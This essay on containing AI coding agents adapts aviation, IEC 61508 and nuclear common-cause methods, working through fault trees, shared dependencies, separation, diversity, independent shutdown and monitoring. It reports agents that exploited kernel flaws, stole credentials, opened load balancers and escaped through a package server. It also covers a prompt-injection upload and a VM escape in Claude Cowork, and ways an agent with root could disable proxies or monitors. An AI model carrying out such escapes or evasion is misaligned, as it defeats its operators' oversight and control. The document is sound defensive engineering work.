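Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence. Suppose the coding agent's harmful action is to start an unsigned program in production under another account's name and have it send customer data to an unapproved address. All four layers should stop this.

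| Layer | It has failed if |
|---|---|
| Identity | The cluster accepts a request from the agent's pod under another account's name |
| Permission | That account can start workloads in production |
| Admission | The unsigned image starts |
| Network | The new pod connects to the unapproved address |

These definitions also show when the company can't count on all four layers. If a faulty rule gave the agent's own account access to production, the agent wouldn't need to use another identity, so the identity layer would have nothing to stop. If the agent sent the data to the approved code host, it would bypass the network layer. Each of these routes needs a separate analysis that counts fewer layers.

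### List what the layers depend on

For each item a layer relies on, the team asks whether the layer could allow the action if that item were wrong, broken or under the agent's control. "Yes" in this matrix means that it could.

| Dependency | Identity | Permission | Admission | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration: template and pipeline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credential: the administrator's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
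| Kernel of the machine that runs the agent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vendor: the cluster's server software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Operators: the engineers who review rule changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assumption: every pod has the expected label | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assumption: the agent cannot edit the template | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kernel row is easy to overlook. An agent that controls a machine's kernel can read the tokens of other pods on that machine, start containers without going through the cluster, and change the machine's network rules. The permission check still works because it runs on a different machine. In the vendor row, one server program checks identity, permissions and admission. A separate plugin enforces the network rules, but it gets them from that server.

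Diagrams of the intended design are a poor source for this matrix. *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* (Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt, 2014) points out that aircraft schematics don't adequately cover how engineers physically install the hardware, especially where space is tight. An architecture diagram has the same weakness if it shows tokens and network rules in separate boxes when both are on one machine. It is safer to inspect the running system and list every account that can change each layer.

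### Draw the fault tree

The top event of a fault tree is the outcome the team wants to avoid. Below it, the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. For the coding agent, let F1 to F4 be the four layers' own individual failures, P a pipeline error that disables all four layers, and C misuse of the administrator credential. A reviewer's mistake or an agent's edit to the template takes effect through the pipeline, so P includes both.

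- All four layers let the action through (AND)
  - The identity layer fails: F1 or P or C
  - The permission layer fails: F2 or P or C
  - The admission layer fails: F3 or P or C
  - The network layer fails: F4 or P or C

P appears four times in the tree, but it is one event. If it happens, it happens in all four places. The same is true of C, so the tree simplifies to

all four fail = P or C or (F1 and F2 and F3 and F4)

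A cut set is any set of events that causes the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. P and F1 together form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because P is enough by itself. The minimal cut sets here are P alone, C alone, and the four separate failures together.

Take 0.01 for each layer's own failure, 0.001 for the pipeline error and 0.0005 for misuse of the credential. All these numbers are illustrative. Adding up the minimal cut sets gives

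P(all four fail) ≈ 0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0015

That is about one in 670, not one in 100 million. The sum slightly overcounts because two cut sets could occur at once, but the error here is less than one in a million.

A team can list every cause and still miscalculate the probability that all four layers fail together. Each layer's total failure probability is about 0.0115, including the shared causes. Multiplying the four totals gives roughly one in 57 million, which is too low because the calculation treats one pipeline error as four unrelated ones.

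If the company moves the network rules to a separate pipeline but keeps the administrator credential, P no longer opens the network layer. P then defeats containment only if F4 also occurs.

| Minimal cut set | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Credential misuse | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Pipeline error alone | 0.001 | No longer enough |
| Pipeline error and the network layer's own failure | Not minimal | 0.00001 |
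| Four separate failures | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Total | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |

The new pipeline can fail, but if its error rate is also 0.001, both pipelines fail together only once in a million. The total risk falls by two-thirds because the credential still reaches every layer, and the credential now accounts for about 98% of the remaining risk. If the credential could not edit the network rules either, no single listed event would open all four layers, and the total would be about 0.000015.

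### What aviation would ask

Airliner designers have to look for shared causes before an aircraft can carry passengers. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, they must assume that any single element can fail, however unlikely the failure, and ensure that it would not be catastrophic. Multiple failures count as a "single failure" unless the designer can show that they are independent.

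By that standard, the coding agent's four layers count as one until the company shows otherwise. If the company regards an escape as catastrophic, the pipeline and the credential each make the design unacceptable. Cutting the chance of credential misuse tenfold would not help, because the rule applies regardless of probability. The FAA also requires that no common cause affect both a part and whatever contains its failure. A coding agent that can edit the repository where its own limits are stored would violate this second requirement.

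Aircraft makers use three kinds of common-cause analysis, all of which a containment team could adapt:

- Particular risk analysis follows one damaging event, such as a fire, through every system it could reach. A containment team could do this for a stolen signing key or a malicious software update.
- Zonal safety analysis goes through the aircraft area by area to find equipment that could be damaged together. For an agent, the areas are machines, clusters and cloud accounts.
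- Common mode analysis looks for evidence that supposedly independent failures really are independent, including mistakes in requirements, design and maintenance. The company would have to show, for example, that the authors of two rules had not copied the same faulty example.

The FAA also pays special attention to failures that go unnoticed when they happen. In its worked example, two failures have a joint probability of one in a billion, but the pair still breaks the rules because one of them can stay hidden for 1,000 hours. That gives the hidden failure a probability of 0.004, which is above the limit of 0.001. A faulty template is also a hidden failure. If the company releases one a year and notices within nine hours, the chance that one is live at a random moment is about 0.001. If it takes a month to notice, the chance is about 0.08.

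However, aviation's methods were not designed to handle an opponent, so their questions apply to AI agents better than aviation failure rates do. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events it covers, and SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* leaves out security threats.

### What the IEC 61508 checklist would ask

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a way to estimate the beta factor without failure records. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes the method. An engineer answers about 40 yes-or-no questions, adds up the points for each yes, and reads beta from a table. The result is between 0.5% and 5% for the part that makes decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and equipment such as valves.

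*A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) counts 37 questions in the standard and adds 33, many of them about people and training. Most have a plausible counterpart for an agent.

| Question about industrial equipment | Question about the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Do the channels' signal cables run separately? | Does each layer get its rules through a separate pipeline? |
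| Do different people maintain each channel at different times? | Do different administrators change each layer on different days? |
| Do the sensors use different physical principles? | Does one check read the command and another the destination? |
| Do locked cabinets or similar barriers limit access? | Can each credential edit only one layer? |
| After a failure, do staff inspect similar items? | When one layer fails, does the team test the others? |

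The scores are less useful. Govardhan Rao and colleagues object that the standard doesn't explain how it assigns points. In their own version, an engineer rates ten defences and multiplies the result by a ceiling of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on whether the organisation's safety culture is strong, moderate or poor. That one judgement about culture can triple the result. Their example, a system that protects against excess pressure, gets a beta of 5.6%, but would get 16.8% with the same ratings and a poor safety culture.

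Single improvements also have little effect on the checklist's result. SINTEF notes that better separation alone may not change the standard's beta at all. In the method from Govardhan Rao and colleagues, the coding agent's company would have a beta of 10% if it had a strong safety culture but the lowest rating on all ten defences. If moving the network rules then raised its separation rating from lowest to highest, beta would fall only to 9.1%. In the fault tree, the same move removes two-thirds of the risk.

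Field data also suggest that the standard's upper limit can be too low. In an example from SINTEF, 54 of 346 level sensors had hidden failures, 13 of them in three shared events. That makes beta 24% if every failed sensor counts, or 13% if each shared event counts as two failures. The data don't show whether the sensors in each event protected the same equipment, so both figures may be too high for a single system. IEC (2010) presents the method as being for hardware-related failures, so a containment team would do better to use the questions and ignore the percentage.

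### Break the shared parts on purpose

A matrix is only a prediction until someone tests it. To test it, the company can build a copy of its cluster with no real data, break one shared dependency, and run a script that attempts a harmless forbidden action. The script could start an unsigned test image in a mock production area and send a fixed string to an address that the company owns but has not approved. The agent should stay switched off because the test weakens its containment.

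In normal use, the first refusal ends an attempt, so nobody learns whether the later layers would also have refused. The script therefore has to test each layer directly while the fault stays in place. It gives the permission layer a request from an account that has passed the identity check, gives the admission layer a request from an account that may start workloads, and tests the network layer from a pod that is already running. These are the results the matrix predicts for the coding agent:

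| What the team breaks | Identity | Permission | Admission | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Denies | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| Pipeline applies the "debug" profile | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| The same, after the network rules move | Allows | Allows | Allows | Denies |
| Pods lose the expected label | Denies | Denies | Allows | Allows |
| Signature check stops and fails open | Denies | Denies | Allows | Denies |

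If a result differs from the prediction, the matrix is wrong. For example, if the network layer allowed the connection after the move, the new pipeline might still be copying values from the old template.

Testing each layer alone cannot reveal this pattern, because it gives four separate failure rates that don't show whether the layers fail on the same days. Ordinary tests will also rarely coincide with the shared fault. If a pipeline error is active on one day in 1,000, daily tests have a 74% chance of missing it over 300 days. A test run during the error will find only one open layer, which the team may repair as an isolated fault.

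Breaking the pipeline on purpose guarantees the rare condition, so a few attempts are enough to show which layers still work. The test doesn't show how often the pipeline breaks in practice, so the estimate of 0.001 still has to come from records. The copy may also differ from the real cluster in ways that affect the result.

Pan and colleagues recommend a similar approach for agents in general, including tests with deliberate tool faults, corrupted memory and unauthorised targets. They cite experiments by Tan and colleagues in which an agent's reliability depended on both the model and the software around it. Those experiments support testing with deliberate faults, but they don't show how containment layers behave when a shared part fails.

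### What counts as evidence

The perspective paper by Pan and colleagues adapts existing engineering methods to AI. It advises against multiplying the reliabilities of components unless there is evidence that they are independent. Because evidence can go out of date, it also advises teams to record any change to a model, prompt, tool or policy and retest whatever the change affects. The coding agent's matrix would therefore need an update whenever the company changes a pipeline or switches models.

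This approach requires a team to define failures in advance and record how much the system is used. Pan and colleagues found no such field records for agents, so they give no agent failure rates. They instead analyzed self-driving cars, for which mileage is available. Waymo's rate of disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, seemed to be falling slightly, but the trend was no longer clear once they accounted for the uneven monthly counts. The same caution applies to containment logs, because 10,000 blocked requests from one agent stuck in a loop are much weaker evidence than 10,000 unrelated attempts.

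Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested whether agents fail independently. In their main experiment, one agent passed its work to another on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, and ordinary code scored the results. On the 6,000 tasks where both agents ran the same model, one failed on 39.4% and the other on 37.2%. If those failures were independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%.

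Part of this overlap could come from the handoff, since a bad result from one agent makes the next one's work harder. But the effect also appeared in tests where the agents never saw each other's output. Using a different model for one agent weakened the effect, but choosing one from a different company made no consistent further difference. The replacement models also differed in ability, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from using a different model and how much from using a better or worse one.

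Bhardwaj and colleagues then calculated a guaranteed minimum for the probability that all four agents pass, without assuming that the agents fail independently. Their method takes the measured pass rates for single agents, pairs and trios, allows for sampling error, and finds the lowest probability consistent with those rates. In a test with 717 tasks, all four agents passed 53.3% of the time. The guaranteed minimum was 24.6% using the rates for single agents and pairs, and 41.2% when trios were included.

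They also warn against fitting a standard formula for dependence to such data. In a simulation where the formula was wrong but matched every individual and pairwise rate, its supposed lower bound was valid in 36% of trials with 250 tasks but only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

For containment, a team can use the same kind of calculation to estimate an upper limit on the probability that all four layers miss the same attempt. The simplest version needs no software, only the results from two layers, because all four cannot miss together more often than any two of them do. If a team makes 3,000 independent attempts and a particular pair of layers never misses the same one, it can be about 95% confident that all four miss together on fewer than one attempt in 1,000.

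Making the attempts independent is difficult. The method from Bhardwaj and colleagues assumes that tasks are independent draws from a fixed mix, and that the models and their arrangement don't change. If the company makes all 3,000 attempts in one afternoon, they share one template, which is either sound or faulty for all of them, so they provide almost no information about how often the pipeline fails. An agent that learns from its refusals also changes the mix of attempts. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, and the published tests used at most four parts.

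### Causes that nobody listed

The people who built the layers know them best, but they are likely to share assumptions that keep them from noticing a cause, so an outsider should write at least one list of causes.

Comparing two lists of shared causes gives a rough idea of how many are missing from both. Suppose the builders find 12 causes, an outsider finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The outsider found half of the builders' causes. If the outsider also found half of all the causes, there are about 20, and the two lists cover 16 of them. But if some causes are hard for anyone to spot, both lists will omit them, and the true number will be higher.

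The tree should therefore include a general term for unlisted causes, as reactor analysts' models do. If that term again covers between 1% and 10% of each layer's own failures, the total risk once the network rules have moved is between about 0.0006 and 0.0015, instead of 0.0005. At the upper end, unlisted causes make up two-thirds of the risk.

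## Which separations help, and what do they cost?

Suppose the coding agent's company gives the network rules their own pipeline and their own administrator credential. The shared causes on its list then contribute only about 0.000015 to the risk, while causes nobody has listed may add between 0.0001 and 0.001. Separation, which removes a shared part, works only on causes the team knows about. Diversity, which means making the layers work in different ways, also gives some protection against unknown causes, but two very different checks will still fail together if both depend on the part that breaks. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, NRC, 1994) treats diversity as an addition to independence, not a replacement for it.

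Each separation removes one thing that the layers share, but usually leaves something else in common.

| What the layers share | Separation | What may still be shared |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator credential | One credential per layer | A login service that can reset them all |
| Template and pipeline | A separate source for at least one layer | Wrong values that engineers copy across |
| Moment of release | Changing one layer at a time | Faults that the tests between changes overlook |
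| The agent's machine | Enforcing limits on another machine | Services the agent must still reach |
| Method of checking | Fixed rules in one layer, an AI judge in another | Actions that are hard for both |
| Route for stopping the agent | A shutdown that does not go through the layers | Staff who decide not to use it |

### Administrators, sources and releases

Under the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a reactor operator can rule out a common-cause failure by showing that different parts of a digital system can each perform the safety function. Those parts cannot share a power supply, memory or communications module whose failure would defeat the function. They also cannot share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. In a cloud system, the equivalent tools include the deployment pipeline, the security scanner and the administrators' console.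 The coding agent's original layers would fail this test even though they do very different jobs.

Separate credentials help only if no single account can replace them. If one login service can reset the passwords of all four administrators, anyone who controls that service controls all four layers. The company could keep the network administrator's account outside that service, but it would then need another safe way to recover that account's password if it were lost.

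The company doesn't have to separate everything. Once the network layer has moved, putting the admission layer on a third pipeline would cut the pipeline-error risk from one in 100,000 to about one in 10 million. The total risk would hardly change, because unlisted causes still add at least one in 10,000. The company would probably gain more by making the network layer differ from the others in more ways.

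Staged rollout separates changes in time. Companies usually send a change to a few machines first, which limits how many clusters a bad template reaches, but the template still opens all four layers on each of them. For containment, a company should also change one layer at a time and test from inside the agent's pod before changing the next. A test that misses a fault once will probably miss it again. So if each of the three tests between the first layer and the last finds nine faults in ten, a faulty change probably has a higher chance of passing all three than the one in 1,000 it would have if the tests missed faults independently.

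Staging also delays security fixes. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents found that their machine's kernel had a recently published flaw, adapted the public exploit and gained full control of the machine. A company could let fixes for known flaws skip the stages, though this would occasionally cause an outage.

### Enforcement outside the agent's machine

Preckshot divides a system into blocks, the smallest parts whose internal failures can be expected not to spread. Designers sometimes argue that two programs on one computer are independent because the operating system keeps them apart. Preckshot finds this argument hard to defend because it depends on the operating system being reliable.

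Anthropic applied a similar test to Claude Cowork, its desktop agent. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, called the guest, which has its own kernel. Of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic counts, two work from outside the guest's kernel and would keep working if an agent gained root access, or full control of the guest. The guest enforces the other four.

Those four mechanisms depend on one kernel, so one kernel flaw could defeat all of them. Anthropic's support page lists network filtering, limits on system calls (requests that programs make to the kernel) and separation between users' sessions among the virtual machine's controls. A kernel controls which user may open a file and which system calls a program may make, and an agent with root access can generally change those permissions.

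If each of the six mechanisms independently missed one attempt in ten, all six would miss the same attempt one time in a million. If the four in the guest always fail together, they count as one mechanism, so there are effectively three and the rate rises to one in 1,000. Anthropic kept those four minimal because it relied on the outer two for most of the protection.

In July 2026 the security company Accomplish AI showed that the file boundary also depended on the guest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the guest on a Mac had a writable connection to the host computer's file system. Only the guest's root user was supposed to have access to this connection, but the researchers became root through a flaw in the Linux kernel, and the agent could then reach everything the logged-in user could. Accomplish AI estimated that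 about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. Because the connection already gave root too much access, the agent did not have to break the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine.

TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* describes a move to run Cowork in the cloud by default. This takes the guest off the user's Mac, but any local version still needs a narrower connection to the host's files.

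The guest's controls also share the disk image the guest starts from. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* records that several versions of Cowork checked that the image was present and had the right version marker, but not that its contents were unchanged. A malicious program already running under the user's account could alter the image, and every later session would start from the altered copy. An agent confined to the guest could not carry out this attack, because it starts on the host.

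Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a similar design, in which each agent runs in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It lists five layers: the hypervisor, the network, the container engine, the workspace and a proxy for credentials. Before treating these as five independent layers, a customer should find out which would still hold against an agent with root access in its virtual machine.

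### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI's new design for its research clusters requires high-risk code to run in a virtual machine. It applies one set of network controls at the sandbox and another at the cluster, so an agent that defeats the first should still face the second. OpenAI is also adding controls to prevent workloads, and any services they take over, from changing their own network boundaries or creating new routes out.

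This last change addresses what the agents did on 19 July, when they used stolen credentials to create load balancers after gaining administrator rights over a cluster. Load balancers pass traffic from the internet to internal machines, so this potentially exposed part of OpenAI's research system. A firewall gives little protection if the workload behind it can create a connection that bypasses it.

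The new rules bar high-risk workloads from direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies cached web content when a task needs it. For other research workloads, that service is allowed to fetch live pages, but only case by case. The cache needs particular attention because agents had already escaped through both the package server and OpenAI's earlier web gateway. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk workloads can still reach.

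OpenAI has described these changes, but some are unfinished, and it has reported no test results for the new network layers. It also does not say whether one pipeline or one administrator configures both layers. Agents defeated the earlier repair of the package server within two days, which is a reason for caution.

The best evidence for the idea comes from before the redesign, when OpenAI's network control stopped an agent that had root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox. The control ran outside that machine, and the agent might have been able to disable one inside it. But the agent then got out through the package server, which the network had to allow, so enforcing the control from outside did not block that route.

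### Tying access to the session

Cowork had the same problem when hidden instructions led it to use an attacker's key to upload a user's files to Anthropic's own interface, which was an approved address. Anthropic had thought of its list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function at that address, which in this case included uploading files to anyone's account.

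Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that intercepts traffic to its interface and passes only requests that carry the session's own token. A request with an attacker's key now fails even if its destination is approved. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent, as OpenAI's agents had made the package server do.

Anthropic put the proxy inside the guest virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, whereas the request's origin can be identified inside the guest. But an agent with root access to the guest might be able to change or bypass the proxy. A proxy on the host could also identify the guest's traffic, and it wouldn't depend on the guest's kernel. The host seems like the better place for the proxy if an agent gaining root access is a serious concern.

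The coding agent's company could apply the same fix to its code host. A proxy outside the agent's pod would add the company's token to each request and reject any request that already carried a different token, so the agent could not upload source code to an attacker's account. The company should also limit the token to the repositories the agent works on, or the agent could still publish a secret in one of the company's public repositories.

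### The differences that count

Preckshot sorts diversity into six kinds and ranks the options within each by their effect. All six have some counterpart in a cloud system.

| Kind | Example from a reactor | Counterpart for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analogue and digital equipment | A fixed address rule and an AI judge |
| Equipment | Computers with different processor types | Different hypervisors or kernels |
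| Function | Inserting control rods and adding boron | Blocking a connection and keeping secrets off the machine |
| Human | Different companies | A separate team or supplier for one layer |
| Signal | Pressure and neutron flux | Network traffic and the agent's own log |
| Software | Different algorithms | Separately designed policy engines |

Buying from a different manufacturer can add very little diversity. Preckshot ranks two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above the same design from two manufacturers, and notes that suppliers have sold the same circuit board under different labels. Two security products built on one open-source engine have the same problem. Preckshot's software list ranks changing the programming language last, which fits the coding-agent experiment in which Rust and Pascal programs failed on the same cases. The ranking also fits the action-gate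 results, where adding fixed rules to an AI judge helped more than adding a second judge.

The rankings are based on engineering judgement. A later NRC method scores diversity, but NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that reviewers should not accept it as the only evidence of adequate diversity.

Research on operating systems gives some direct evidence. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, counted how many published vulnerabilities affected more than one of 11 operating systems between 1994 and 2011. The number was low for several combinations of systems. Their count probably overstates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that a single attack would work on every system that shares a vulnerability. They also warn that limitations in the public database prevent firm conclusions.

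The choice of operating systems makes a large difference. *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures* (Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues, 2019) studied six server operating systems from 2012 to 2017. Three, from Ubuntu, Red Hat and Novell, used the Linux kernel, and flaws in that kernel made up 40% of their vulnerabilities on average. A company that ran its agent on Ubuntu and its network gateway on Red Hat would therefore have a large common source of flaws despite using two suppliers. The overlap would be smaller than 40% if the two used different kernel versions, since not every flaw affects every version.

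Even quite different systems can fail on the same requests. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes Koopman and DeVale's test of operating systems built to the POSIX standard. The two most diverse systems still had a 9.7% exposure to common-mode failure in their system calls. The test measured how well the systems handled bad inputs, so the figure is not a rate of shared security holes.

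*Toward Understanding Operating System Defects* (2026) compared Android, Linux and HarmonyOS and found significantly different distributions of defects, although some of the systems had characteristics in common. This supports the general point only indirectly, because two systems can have different mixes of defects and still share a serious one.

The older studies also count flaws that people had found and reported. Garcia and colleagues expect diversity to help partly because an attacker needs time to find a separate flaw in each system, and someone may patch the first flaw before the attacker finds the last. OpenAI's agents found several unknown flaws in one product within weeks and stored what they had learned, so agents may need much less time. Using different systems still makes an agent do more work, but a company can't assume that the work will take longer than patching a flaw.

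### A shutdown that does not depend on the layers

The NRC expects reactor control rooms to have displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system. An operator may propose another approach if it gives comparable safety. AI agents need a similarly independent way to stop them, because an agent with administrator rights over a cluster could undo a stop command sent through that cluster.

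The coding agent's company could revoke the agent's access to the model at the model supplier without relying on any of the four layers. The agent would then be unable to plan another step. Programs it had already started would keep running, so the company should also be able to disconnect the machines through its cloud provider. The credential for disconnecting them should be able to stop workloads but not edit rules, and staff should keep it outside the cluster and test it regularly.

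Stopping everything can be slow without such preparation. OpenAI began blocking its ExploitGym test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family. On 29 July they found another version of the model and shut that down too. In its guidance, the NRC warns of a similar problem in reactors, where operators may take longer to correct a partial response that falsely indicates success than a complete failure.

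OpenAI is building tools that can stop tests by workload, agent or task. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also working on stopping tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. These tools need to work even when agents control the cluster, as they did on 19 July.

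A shutdown route adds its own risk, since an attacker or a mistaken alert could trigger it and halt legitimate work. For most companies, stopping a coding agent unnecessarily does much less harm than an escape would.

### Duplicate rules and extra components

Separate copies of a rule can become different over time. Suppose the sandbox and the cluster each have a list of approved addresses, and each list wrongly allows 2% of the 10,000 addresses it should block. One list alone would leave 200 of them open. If the errors are independent and a connection needs approval from both lists, only about four would be open. An agent that tries every address needs only one open address, so someone still has to find and correct the errors.

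Drift is hard to notice because a mistake in one list has no visible effect while the other list blocks the connection. An automatic comparison can find the differences, but it should have read-only access to both lists. If it overwrites one list with the other, all 200 wrong addresses are open again. A list that becomes too strict stops useful work, and staff may be tempted to loosen both lists.

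Each extra component can also add flaws. Anthropic found that widely used hypervisors and system-call filters held up across its products, while its own proxy failed. Suppose existing layers miss a share P of attempts, and a new layer would independently miss a share r of those. If flaws in the new layer open a way around everything with probability b, the total becomes about rP + b. The new layer helps only if

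b < (1 − r)P

With P at one in 1,000 and r at one in ten, b has to be below 0.0009. If the existing layers miss only one attempt in 100,000, b has to be below 0.000009. Another component is therefore less likely to improve containment that already works well. This favours removing a shared dependency over adding a layer, and using well-tested components in any layer the company does add.

### Expertise

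A company that uses different systems needs people who understand each of them. Preckshot warns that hiring an organisation with little experience of reactor protection may guarantee not only diversity but also basic errors that experienced engineers would avoid.

Having a new, less skilled team build the second layer can be worthwhile, because a less reliable layer that fails independently can add more protection than a better one that shares the first layer's faults. That advantage disappears if the new team's mistakes give the agent a way around the other layers.

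Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as protection against uncertainty and says engineers use more of it when they know less or when failure would do more harm. By that reasoning, a laboratory testing a new model's hacking ability with its safety filters off should use more diversity than a company whose agent edits documentation and has no secrets to steal.

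### Isolation and monitoring

Isolation can also hide an agent from the people protecting the system. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches programs on a computer for signs of attack. This software could not see inside the virtual machine that confined Cowork's agent, so security staff saw only a single process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

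A sensor inside the guest could record individual commands, though an agent with root access might disable it. A sensor outside could monitor network traffic and changes to shared files without depending on the guest, but would record less of what the agent was doing. Using both makes sense, with an alert if the inside sensor stops reporting.

Isolation also made Cowork less reliable. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic made Cowork more dependable by moving the part that plans and calls tools onto the host and leaving code execution in the virtual machine. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code. But Anthropic's support page shows that the application's own permission system now controls some file access and web requests on the host, so Cowork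 relies on one more piece of custom software.

OpenAI plans a common monitoring baseline that would cover identity, networks and the control plane in all its research environments. This could catch many more attacks. Suppose three of ten environments have no useful monitoring, and monitoring catches 90% of attacks where it exists. If attacks are spread evenly, 63% are caught. A common system that covers all ten environments but is down during one attack in 100 would catch about 89%.

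But if the common system goes down, all ten environments lose their monitoring at once, and an agent may take it down deliberately. The agents that took over OpenAI's cluster on 19 July gained tokens for its secrets management and cloud identity services, and such access could help an agent switch monitoring off. The baseline still seems worth having, because gaps in coverage let earlier activity go unnoticed. It should send its records to storage that the monitored machines can't alter, under a credential that no research workload can reach.

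A few alarms should also work without the common system. OpenAI is adding tripwires (decoys that legitimate work has no reason to touch) and automated probes that test whether its controls still work. A tripwire that reports through the common system won't raise an alert when that system is down. A separate alert for one unmistakable event, such as a new administrator account on a cluster, would take little effort to add and could still reach staff while the rest of the monitoring was down.
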